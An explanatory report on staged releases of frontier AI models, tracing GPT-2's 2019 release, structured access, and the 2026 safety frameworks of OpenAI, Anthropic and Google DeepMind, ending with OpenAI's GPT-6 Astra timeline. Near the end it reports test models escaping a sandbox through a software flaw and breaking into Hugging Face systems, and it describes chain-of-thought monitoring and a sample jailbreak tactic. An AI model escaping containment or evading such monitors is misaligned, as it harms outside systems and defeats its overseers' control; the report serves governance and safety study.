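# Staged release of frontier AI models: limited previews, trusted-partner programmes and safety frameworks

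## What a staged release is and how it differs from general availability

In a staged release, a developer first gives an AI model to a small group, or offers it under tight restrictions, and later enlarges the group or loosens the restrictions. The process usually ends with general availability, when any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model. In 2026, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) all released leading models in stages, mostly because the models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

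Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed the usual course. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and started with selected cybersecurity partners, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Two weeks later, developers and businesses around the world could use it through Google's paid services, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, though free users were still waiting, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. This still counts as general availability because a subscription fee is an ordinary condition of access, unlike approval by the company's vetting team.

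Developers use two main arrangements short of general availability. A limited preview is a temporary stage in which a small, named or approved group uses a model meant for wider release. A trusted-partner programme is a standing arrangement that gives vetted users a model, or some of a model's abilities, that others cannot use. Google first released Argon through a trusted-partner programme called Fairwind. Google vets the organisations, admits only approved teams and, as Business Today reported, forbids partners to resell or share their access.

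A model's name does not reliably show whether its release is staged. Google still labelled Gemini 3.1 Pro a "preview" in October 2026, although *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists it among the models then open to the public. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software, and had no plan to make it generally available.

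Developers give three aims for staging a release. It lets them test a model's safeguards (the trained refusals, output filters, monitoring and account checks that limit harm) on a small number of users first. It gives the people who maintain software time to fix flaws before the wider public has a tool for finding them. It also lets developers learn from real use, which advance testing can't fully reproduce.

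Whatever the aim, a company may choose to stage a release, its own published rules may require it, or a government may ask for it, and these causes can overlap. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) attributed the model's limited preview to a request from the US government, and also cited the company's uncertainty about how people might use the model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI did not say whether either reason alone would have been enough.

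### Six choices that set a stage

For each stage, the developer has to decide who gets access, which abilities to unlock, which safeguards to run, which product will include the model, where users may be located, and how long the stage will last.

The group can be very small. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first users of GPT-5.6 were about 20 organisations. OpenAI took no applications and kept no waiting list, according to its *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

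A developer can give users access to a system while withholding some of its abilities. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an early example, Google's image-analysis service, which recognised only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities. Google also limited which customers could use the feature. Safeguards can also differ between users of the same model. During the GPT-5.6 preview, approved organisations could get versions with relaxed safeguards alongside the standard ones, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

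What people can build depends on which products include the model. OpenAI offered the GPT-5.6 preview through its API, the interface other software uses to call a model, and through its coding tool Codex, but not in ChatGPT. Participants needed separate approval for the API and Codex. OpenAI also warned them that connections that appeared to come from unsupported countries might fail. The company announced no date for general availability. Without a set date, a developer can wait if tests go badly, but customers outside the preview cannot plan.

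The six choices can change independently. A developer can admit thousands of new users in the same week that it tightens the filters, so an announcement of "wider access" means little unless readers know which of the six has changed.

### Sequences and tiers

Some restricted releases are steps in a sequence that ends in general availability. Others are access tiers, which set a lasting level of access based on who the user is, with no promise that everyone will eventually get the model.

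A limited preview and a release restricted to approved customers can look the same from outside in their first weeks. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to select customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to expose weaknesses). NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI promised to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the coming weeks. Access to a limited preview also expands in steps, but OpenAI did not promise access to anyone outside the tier.

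Being admitted to one restricted group does not guarantee admission to another. OpenAI told members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which includes identity checks, that membership did not entitle them to access the GPT-5.6 preview.

Mythos Preview is harder to classify because the sequence of stages runs across several models. Anthropic limited the model to its partners but said it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of the same class at scale. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic said it first wanted safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try new ones on a less risky Claude Opus model. The capability is supposed to become generally available even though Mythos Preview stays restricted.

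Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose making tiers permanent public policy. They separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain it, and propose three tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. Each system would be rated on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use together with its safety record. The highest of these four ratings would set its tier, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. They want bodies such as national AI safety institutes to run the scheme, whereas developers ran the tiers themselves in the 2026 releases described above.

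### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Staged release took shape in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that is modest by current standards. OpenAI announced it on 14 February. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and its full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values that a network learns in training. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code.

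OpenAI withheld the model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the work, but thought that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

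It is unclear whether OpenAI planned the stages from the start. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, describes the February release as the first stage of a deliberate process. In August 2019, MIT Technology Review described "staged release" as a revised stance that the company took in May. In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It released four sizes of the model over nine months.

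| Month in 2019 | Size released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Blog post and technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from the larger models, part of the training text, a baseline method for detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a trained detection model |

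Early posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, which OpenAI later corrected as a counting error.

Four research groups studied the larger versions before the public had them: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI's standard agreement barred partners from commercial use and from passing the model on. Partners had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

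In its last post on the GPT-2 release, OpenAI listed five findings. People found the model's text convincing. Readers surveyed by Cornell gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and the small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on chosen text) to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company judged too low for use on its own; in August it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it concluded that the field lacked standards for studying bias.

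The finding on misuse is weaker than it sounds because it rested largely on monitoring public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that states and other skilled groups are hard to observe. There is also little reason to credit the staged release for the apparent lack of misuse. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still completed the sequence to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Some researchers considered the staged release a sensible precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. Willison raised the same suspicion about Mythos Preview in 2026, remarking that calling a model too dangerous to release generates publicity, but he concluded that the caution was warranted in that case.

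Solaiman and colleagues found that every partnership took long negotiation, so they suggested vetting participants once and then giving them several models on the same terms, which is close to how a trusted-partner programme works now. They also warned that each added partner raises the chance of a leak. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing their access after publishing unflattering results.

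### From withholding files to controlling use

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, argued that model size was the wrong thing to control in the GPT-2 release, because a smaller model is worse at everything else as well as at generating fake news. More generally, when a developer shares software as information, he saw no amount of information that would be enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. The developer also cannot take the information back or stop the recipient from passing it on.

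Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use an AI system without giving them the files they would need to copy it. It relies on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, when, where, why and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building their own version without them. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved users access over the internet. He declined to count GPT-2 as an example.

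He also addressed the objection that such an arrangement concentrates power in the developer. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that free downloads do not distribute power as widely as people assume, since they give each user the freedom to use a model but no say over what others do with it. The objection stands unless outside bodies actually take on that role.

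*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is more a movement between levels than a level of its own. In one of Solaiman's examples, OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service and added API access seven months later. In another, Stability AI planned in 2022 to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion first as a hosted service and then as a downloadable model, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the hosted launch.

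By 2023 staged release had become standard advice. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, consulted Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Its *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) recommended staged releases and restricted access for the most advanced models until developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards. This made wider release conditional on safeguards, whereas in 2019 OpenAI had weighed a looser mix of considerations, including demand, signs of misuse and the likelihood that others would publish first. The later *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) describes restricted access as using a model through a controlled interface without possessing it, which allows the provider to monitor and limit use.

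### Why hosted access changes what a stage can do

At each stage in 2019, OpenAI put a model's weights (the file of learned parameters) on the internet for anyone to download. A bad result after the May release could have delayed the August one, but OpenAI could not have recalled the model it had already published. The 2026 stages offered hosted access, which kept the weights under the developer's control. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain also cite work in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's downloadable Llama 2 models for under $200 of computing.

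An early stage can therefore serve as a real test, since the developer can act on what it learns. Revoking access stops future use, but it can't take back what a user has already obtained, such as a working attack on software. Approved users can also share passwords or screens, as Solaiman pointed out. And users can train an imitation on a model's answers, a technique known as distillation. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it said it was seeing groups attempt this, according to NDTV.

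### Terms from security and company policy

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maintainers do not know about and have not patched. Anthropic's researchers described one in OpenBSD, an operating system, that let an attacker crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison found what appears to be the fix, dated 25 March 2026, to code written about 27 years earlier. Until the maintainers learned of the flaw, anyone else who found it could have exploited it freely.

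A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might disguise a request for attack code as a school exercise. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so someone who finds one can get many kinds of forbidden help.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 at the start of the limited preview, which let outsiders examine the company's claims before most of them could use the model.

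A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they require. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical".

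## What safety frameworks require before each stage

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote their own safety framework, so their duties differ. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in its framework to release dangerous models in stages. Each must judge the risk, and can count restricted access in its favour. A limited preview is therefore one way to meet a framework's requirements, and the company chooses the preview's size and length.

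### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas in which a model might cause harm on that scale: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has a High and a Critical threshold.

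In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (those with fairly good defences), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. At this level, OpenAI worries mainly that attackers could do far more of what they already do.

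A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- With the help of software tools, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

A model that was given only the goal of shutting down well-defended power companies, then devised a new attack strategy and successfully carried it out, would show evidence of Critical capability even if it exploited no zero-day.

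OpenAI does not define "many" or "hardened", so the rating depends partly on judgement. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the results as a lower bound on what attackers could get from it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, then weighs the results with other evidence. OpenAI can also act before settling on a rating. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

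If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must meet requirements at three stages. During development, it must protect the model with security controls such as strict limits on staff access, layered defences and round-the-clock monitoring. Before large-scale internal deployment, it needs safeguards against misalignment, which here means the model pursuing harmful actions that nobody authorised. Before external deployment, it needs safeguards against misuse by customers. In each case the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard OpenAI does not quantify.

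Once a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 it had not yet specified those safeguards, and it committed to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, pointed out this omission. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

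OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, said the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it intended to revise. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was continuing with smaller runs. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the Astra model Critical and required safeguards to stop malicious users from building new exploits or running complete attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself.

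OpenAI described its aims, its new measures and some test results, but it gave no threshold that an outsider could use to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on what counts as specifying a standard. A strict reading would extend the duty to halt until OpenAI published such a threshold, while on a looser reading the company had specified its safeguards by the time it made the formal rating.

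### The three frameworks compared

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 text with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The last column gives the core commitments of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (core commitments) |
|---|---|---|---|
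| What triggers a duty? | Plans to deploy a frontier model externally; a major new agent, even if only staff use it; a significant change in how an existing model is deployed. At Critical, development itself | The calendar: a Risk Report every 3–6 months. Also the public deployment of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | A model reaching a set capability level, which the company checks for throughout the model's life |
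| What must the company show? | That safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | How large the remaining risks are, and whether the benefits justify them | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve | The company, through internal review |
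| Does a limited preview count as deployment? | Yes, on the plain wording: it is external, and small groups have no exemption | Unclear: a model that only partners can use is neither plainly "publicly deployed" nor "internally deployed" | The core commitments do not distinguish previews from other releases |
| Does restricting access count as a safeguard? | Yes, including gradual expansion to more users | Yes, as part of its existing protections | The core commitments call for mitigation plans but do not name access limits |

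OpenAI gives the most detail on restricted access. To show that it has dealt with a way of misusing a model, the company can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access will not misuse the model. OpenAI calls this last argument "trust-based access". Its examples of supporting measures include identity checks, existing customer relationships, different limits for different users, and "iterated deployment to wider user groups", which means staged release.

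OpenAI lists gradual expansion both as a safeguard and as a way to assess whether trust-based access is working. To assess this, the company would admit more users while watching carefully for abuse. This is sensible, but a developer using this method gets some of the evidence about a safeguard only after people have the model. The first group therefore needs to be small enough that a failure would be tolerable.

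The Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are adequate for the specific deployment the company proposes. Mediocre filters could therefore be adequate for a release to 20 vetted security firms but not for one to the general public. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend different deployment conditions instead of advising against release. Its advice is not binding. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, can do so without the group's involvement, and appoints the group's members.

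Anthropic's policy differs in that most of its duties are not tied to a release. The company publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, covering its publicly deployed models and the internal models that carry unusually high risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic distinguishes these reports from system cards, which come with each new model. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks.

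Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The other two cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, searches for jailbreaks, and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers.

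An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, dealt with stages more directly. It required intensive red-teaming for models on general access, but allowed a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and deployment to sufficiently trusted users. Anthropic also planned a tiered access system at that time (Anthropic, 2026). It would assess a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its intended use, and this vetting would compensate for relaxing the standard safeguards. Mythos Preview's partners later got access on much the same terms, with vetting and monitoring but no blocking.

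Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. The company commits to preparing its response before a model reaches such a level. Google DeepMind (2025, updated April 2026) describes a process of identifying risks, analysing the model's capabilities and deciding explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework added "tracked capability levels" to notice less extreme risks sooner.

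*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomed the new levels and a stricter security standard for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It called the new governance section thin and criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. This criticism also applies to the other two companies, though they name the people who decide.

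### What changed after the first versions

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. In the 2025 version, it dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which it said had no operational role. It also stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear risks to a category for further research.

In 2025 OpenAI began to assess each safeguard separately, a less noticed change that made more difference to staged release. It had previously tested safeguards by rerunning its capability evaluations with them switched on, a method it came to call flawed. A capability test can show whether a model refuses to write an exploit, but it cannot measure the effect of checking the user's identity. Assessing safeguards separately lets OpenAI count restrictions on users as well as changes to the model.

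OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the new version appeared. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. The acknowledgement lets outsiders see that OpenAI has used the clause, but OpenAI itself decides whether the other conditions hold.

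Anthropic made the larger change. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with its 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0 removed that unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026.

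Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. That could make the world more dangerous. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

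Two commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches their protections.

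Neither commitment applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, because Anthropic is then neither safely ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals. This is probably the usual situation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading US companies.

Critics object that Anthropic has dropped a promise outsiders could hold it to. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, one of which is that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. If Anthropic had always meant the old pledge to depend on competitors, it could have written it that way in 2023. People who relied on the unconditional version now have reason to discount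 the promises in the new one.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause voluntarily whenever it thinks that appropriate. According to Mathur, it later moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted this. The delay weakens the claim that a company under competitive pressure will never slow down without a binding rule. It does little to answer the critics' main complaint, because the company was free not to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He called for legislation that would let regulators block commercial releases and even internal deployment.

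The condition about highly capable models may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that the statements are compatible because one concerns the company's trajectory and the other a single model. Anthropic's commitments to delay refer to models, so the announcement alone does not establish whether those commitments apply to any of its current models.

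### Staged access in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists staged access as a possible safety mitigation, along with training a model to refuse requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Examples of staged access include giving only vetted users access through an API, expanding access gradually in response to monitoring after release, and initially withholding a model's weights.

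This lets developers count staged release as a mitigation in their safety cases, but doesn't require them to stage releases. They still have to choose mitigations that suit the risk. If the main risk is that someone will steal the model's weights, for example, restricting who can use the API will do little to reduce it.

The Code also expects developers to write their own frameworks. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for a hypothetical developer, drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter. In the template, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. A company that followed this order in a staged release would describe the risk before choosing who gets access, then explain why the risk is acceptable with those users.

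### Where a staging decision comes from

A developer may stage a release because its published framework requires it, because a government asked for it, or because the developer chose to. One way to identify the reason is to ask whether releasing the model to everyone on the same day would have broken the framework, disregarded a government's request, or only gone against the developer's own judgement.

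GPT-5.6 Sol is mainly an example of a release staged at a government's request, since OpenAI attributed the limited preview to such a request. OpenAI had also rated the model High, so its framework required adequate safeguards before any external deployment, whether a limited preview or a full release. If the safeguards were good enough for the public, the framework gave OpenAI no reason to start with about 20 organisations. The US executive order of June 2026, discussed later, has since given such requests a more formal setting.

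OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its framework, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built those safeguards. It then planned to make the model widely available but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. The framework required OpenAI to reduce the risk, and the company chose to do so by restricting those abilities, although its case for release might have failed without some such restriction.

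OpenAI has also held models back for reasons that its 2025 framework does not fully describe. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) said that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Those standards now include written safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI has published them in outline and applies them as rules, but it adopted them through a series of posts and can change them the same way.

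What can end a restriction depends on why it was imposed. If a framework requires better safeguards, the company should widen access only when it can show that it has them. A restriction made at a government's request may end when the government is satisfied, even if the safeguards have not changed. If the company chose the restriction itself, it can widen access whenever it likes, so a customer or regulator needs to ask for the conditions in writing.

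A company may also have several reasons for a delay and emphasise the most flattering one. It can say that its framework required the delay, which makes the framework look strong, or that it chose to delay, which makes the company look responsible. Outsiders can check the first claim against the framework's text, but they have much less evidence for judging the second.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

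The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence is the company's stated reason for withholding it and the thresholds in the policy.

*Project Glasswing*, an independent summary of the model's system card, attributes the restriction to a sharp increase in cyber capabilities. The model had reached the top of standard hacking benchmarks and could find zero-day vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic therefore gave it to vetted partners for defensive work only. Classifiers monitor those partners' use for signs of abuse but do not block exchanges.

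Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyber capabilities. Version 3.1 (2026) took effect on 2 April and was in force when Anthropic announced the model. The later version 3.4 has the four thresholds described above, on weapons, misalignment and automated research. Its change log lists several revisions after version 3.1, including new wording for two of those thresholds, but no removal of a cybersecurity threshold. So in April 2026, even extreme skill at hacking would not by itself have put a model over any threshold in the policy.

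The remaining commitments to delay do not explain the decision either. They depend on the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic did not say until November that it had met that threshold. Crossing a weapons threshold would have called for strong protections, such as classifiers and jailbreak testing, but a company can offer a model to the public with those protections in place.

This leaves Anthropic's own discretion as the reason for delaying Mythos. Amodei described the decision similarly in his reply to Calvin, which Zvi discusses, listing the delay among the costly steps that Anthropic had taken for safety. Zvi accepts that these steps were costly, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them. Even if that was true of Mythos, the scaling policy did not force the delay.

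The case is evidence against treating a safety framework as the main guide to a company's behaviour. The best-known restricted release of 2026 concerned a danger for which Anthropic's framework had no threshold. Anthropic was more cautious than the framework required, but outsiders could not have used it to predict the restriction or to tell what would justify lifting it.

### Could a developer avoid its rule by calling a release "limited"?

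A developer could try to treat a preview as less than a release and postpone its framework's requirements until general availability. This risk is greatest when the framework does not mention stages, because the developer then decides for itself whether its requirements cover previews.

OpenAI's wording makes the manoeuvre difficult at the start. The company has to evaluate every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, and it needs safeguards against misuse before it deploys a High model externally. It does not define "external deployment", but giving a model to 20 outside organisations is external in any normal sense, even if the release is called a preview. OpenAI's newer process similarly distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next.

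OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly require a reassessment when the company gives more users access to a model. OpenAI judges the safeguards for the deployment it has proposed, so its report on a small preview may rely heavily on how trustworthy the users are. That reasoning becomes weaker as the company admits people it doesn't know. The framework requires a reassessment after a significant change in deployment conditions if the existing report no longer reasonably applies. The examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant features. They don't include an increase in the number of users, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if there is doubt. The November process treats external deployment as a single stage, so it doesn't clearly require a reassessment between a preview for 20 companies and a public release.

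A company acting in good faith would write a new safeguards report before removing a restriction that the old one relied on. Outsiders can check this if the company publishes enough detail. For example, if the first system card relied on vetting and the company later drops the vetting, there should be new evidence about whatever replaces it.

Anthropic's wording also leaves a gap at the first stage. Its Risk Reports must cover publicly deployed models and certain internally deployed ones, but a model offered only to selected partners does not fit neatly into either group. If Anthropic's staff also use the model, the rule for internal models applies only where the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. The risk of misuse by partners would not trigger the rule. The duty to publish an analysis between reports has the same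 gap, because it begins when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model.

Despite this gap, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how it covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. These practices go further than a narrow reading of the policy requires. Anthropic may voluntarily include additional models in its reports, but it could also stop doing so without breaking a clear rule.

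A company can withhold a model from customers for months while thousands of its own employees and automated agents use it. Calvin complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its scaling policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI has such provisions for models rated High in cybersecurity, but they apply only to large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI does not define "large-scale".

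Clearer definitions would remove most of this uncertainty. A framework could define deployment as giving access to anyone outside the company, regardless of the number of users or the name of the programme. It could also require a new decision whenever the developer removes a restriction that its previous risk assessment relied on. Developers could still start with a small group under these rules, but they would have to justify each expansion.

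## How OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra from threshold to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after it first said the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. A model at that level can attack many well-defended systems without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had reached it, so the company had to work out the safeguards while holding the model back. Its posts from those weeks and the system card record, with dates, what it knew, what it stopped and what it required before going on.

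### The first stage is inside the company

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it, while the company's own staff and test systems are using it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They ran without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay inside. The models got out through a software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Limiting which customers could use the models would not have prevented the breach, because it happened during a test.

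OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time of the breach would have stopped it. If so, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in customers' hands. This is hard to avoid because testers have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

OpenAI developed Astra under the rules that followed the breach, in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a staged release within the company. An Astra model had to pass tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended and stays within its authority) before any internal use. OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period before giving more staff access to it as a coding agent. Monitors tracked everything the model did with tools and alerted people who could stop it.

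OpenAI based the monitoring system it later used for customers on this internal one. Like a limited preview, the internal stage gave the company experience with a safeguard before outsiders depended on it.

### 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The next day it told the public that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

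Internal work on Astra could continue only under stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and trigger a security response if they detect a high risk.

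No customer had access at this point. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model, and would recommend security controls to outside testers. Those recommendations mattered after the Hugging Face breach because an outside tester with a weak sandbox could have repeated OpenAI's mistake.

### 18 August: the training pauses

Eleven days later, OpenAI still described its evidence on Astra as preliminary, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had already determined that the model was Critical. Fortune also described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety.

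OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this form of training, a model learns from rewards for successful work. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that engineers had not yet moved to more secure environments. Smaller training runs continued, partly to gather evidence about how the model behaved.

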